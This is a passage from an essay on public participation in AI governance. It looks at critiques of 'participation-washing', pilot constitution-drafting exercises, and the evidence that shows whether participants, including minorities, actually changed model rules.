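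But each developer would need to adopt only one of the three approved constitutions, and would presumably pick the one closest to what it already did. So a constitution that remote residents liked could be approved without any company training a model on it. Congress or the agencies could address this by buying some models trained on each constitution.

### Participation without power

Critics say that processes near the bottom of the scale make a company's decisions look legitimate while the company keeps all the control. Mona Sloane and colleagues argued this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned against "participation-washing", as Chasalow and Levy later did, and urged the field to watch for involvement that exploits participants.

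*Going Public* (2023), by Lara Groves and colleagues, studied public participation in commercial AI labs through 12 interviews with people in the industry and other experts. Interviewees generally thought participation was worthwhile, but it was expensive and companies had no incentive to be open about it. As a result, the labs took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, and the labs have run larger projects since. But the study suggests that the problem can arise without bad faith, when a few enthusiastic employees run a consultation that nobody with authority over the product has agreed to use.

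Some people also contribute without realising it. Bachmann and colleagues point to those who solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), share their location or write reviews. These people help build AI systems, usually without pay, recognition or any say in the design.

Organisers reply that early pilots have to be small. Divya Siddarth, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, told Democracy Technologies that her team could have spent ten years designing a perfect process, but chose to show that the idea was possible. She hopes such exercises will eventually become mandatory or part of fixed standards. Her organisation took no money from the developers and kept editorial control, which makes it harder to dismiss the pilots as publicity.

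This was a good answer in 2023, but it explains why the crowd was small better than why the developer didn't commit to following its decision. A developer could let 100 people choose one default for one model for six months and agree in advance to follow the result. Since 2023, the number of participants has grown much faster than their authority, as Anthropic's later survey of Americans shows.

Developers can also argue that they can't put every safety limit to a vote. A rule against helping someone build a biological weapon protects people all over the world, and a thousand participants in one country have no right to remove it on their behalf. Participants may also lack information that the developer can't safely publish. This argument is surely correct for such rules, but it doesn't apply to most of what people disagree about, such as how readily a chatbot should give medical advice or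 discuss politics. A developer could publish the list of fixed rules before the process starts, so that it can't later reject an unwelcome proposal by calling it unsafe. Frazier's plan includes a version of this, since government evaluators would screen constitutions for undue risk but leave the choice to the council.

Another reply is that non-binding advice can still change rules. OpenAI adopted some changes to its Model Spec after consulting the public, and Anthropic added a principle about disability rights. Advice seems most likely to work when a developer has missed something. If the company had never thought about users who live far from a clinic, it would lose little by fixing the problem once someone pointed it out. But the same advice would probably fail if the company had thought about them and decided that direct medical answers carried too much legal risk. A binding process matters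 most in the second case, where the public and the company want different things.

### Telling the two roles apart

Organisers tend to describe any exercise as giving people a voice, so it helps to look at the details of the procedure.

The wording of the question is the easiest thing to check, because a question that only asks people to check the AI already contains the standard they are meant to apply. Many questions fall between setting values and checking the AI. When X asks whether a note is helpful, raters can apply their own idea of helpfulness, but they can't object to using agreement between left and right as the test. It also matters who chose the subject. A developer that asks the public about tone but never about medical caution still decides for itself how cautious the AI should be on medical questions.

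Processes also differ in whether participants can add options. The share of participants' proposals that reached a vote, and how many of those made it into the result, are better evidence of this than a suggestion box, since moderators may reject suggestions.

Refusals show how much authority the crowd had. In 2025, OpenAI explained why it turned down two popular proposals, which is more than many organisers do, but it did so voluntarily. A duty to explain is stronger if the organiser accepts it before seeing the results, because it then covers recommendations that are awkward to discuss. The explanation should also respond to participants' reasons. Remote residents can't tell from "We have decided to keep our current approach" whether anyone considered the distance to a clinic.

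The hardest evidence to find is a case in which a minority view changed the result. A high level of agreement can't substitute for such a case, as the 2023 experiment with Anthropic shows. Democracy Technologies reports that 56% of participants wanted the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% were against. A statement about correcting historical injustices had 58% in favour and 27% against. The organisers left out both statements because the two opinion groups disagreed on them. If a view with majority support could be left out for this reason, one held by 6% had little chance unless nearly everyone else came to agree with it.

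An organiser that has incorporated a minority's values should be able to show the original statement, the number of people who supported it, and the rule or model behaviour that changed as a result. For the remote residents, the evidence might be an instruction for the chatbot to ask whether the user can reach a doctor, along with test conversations from before and after the change.
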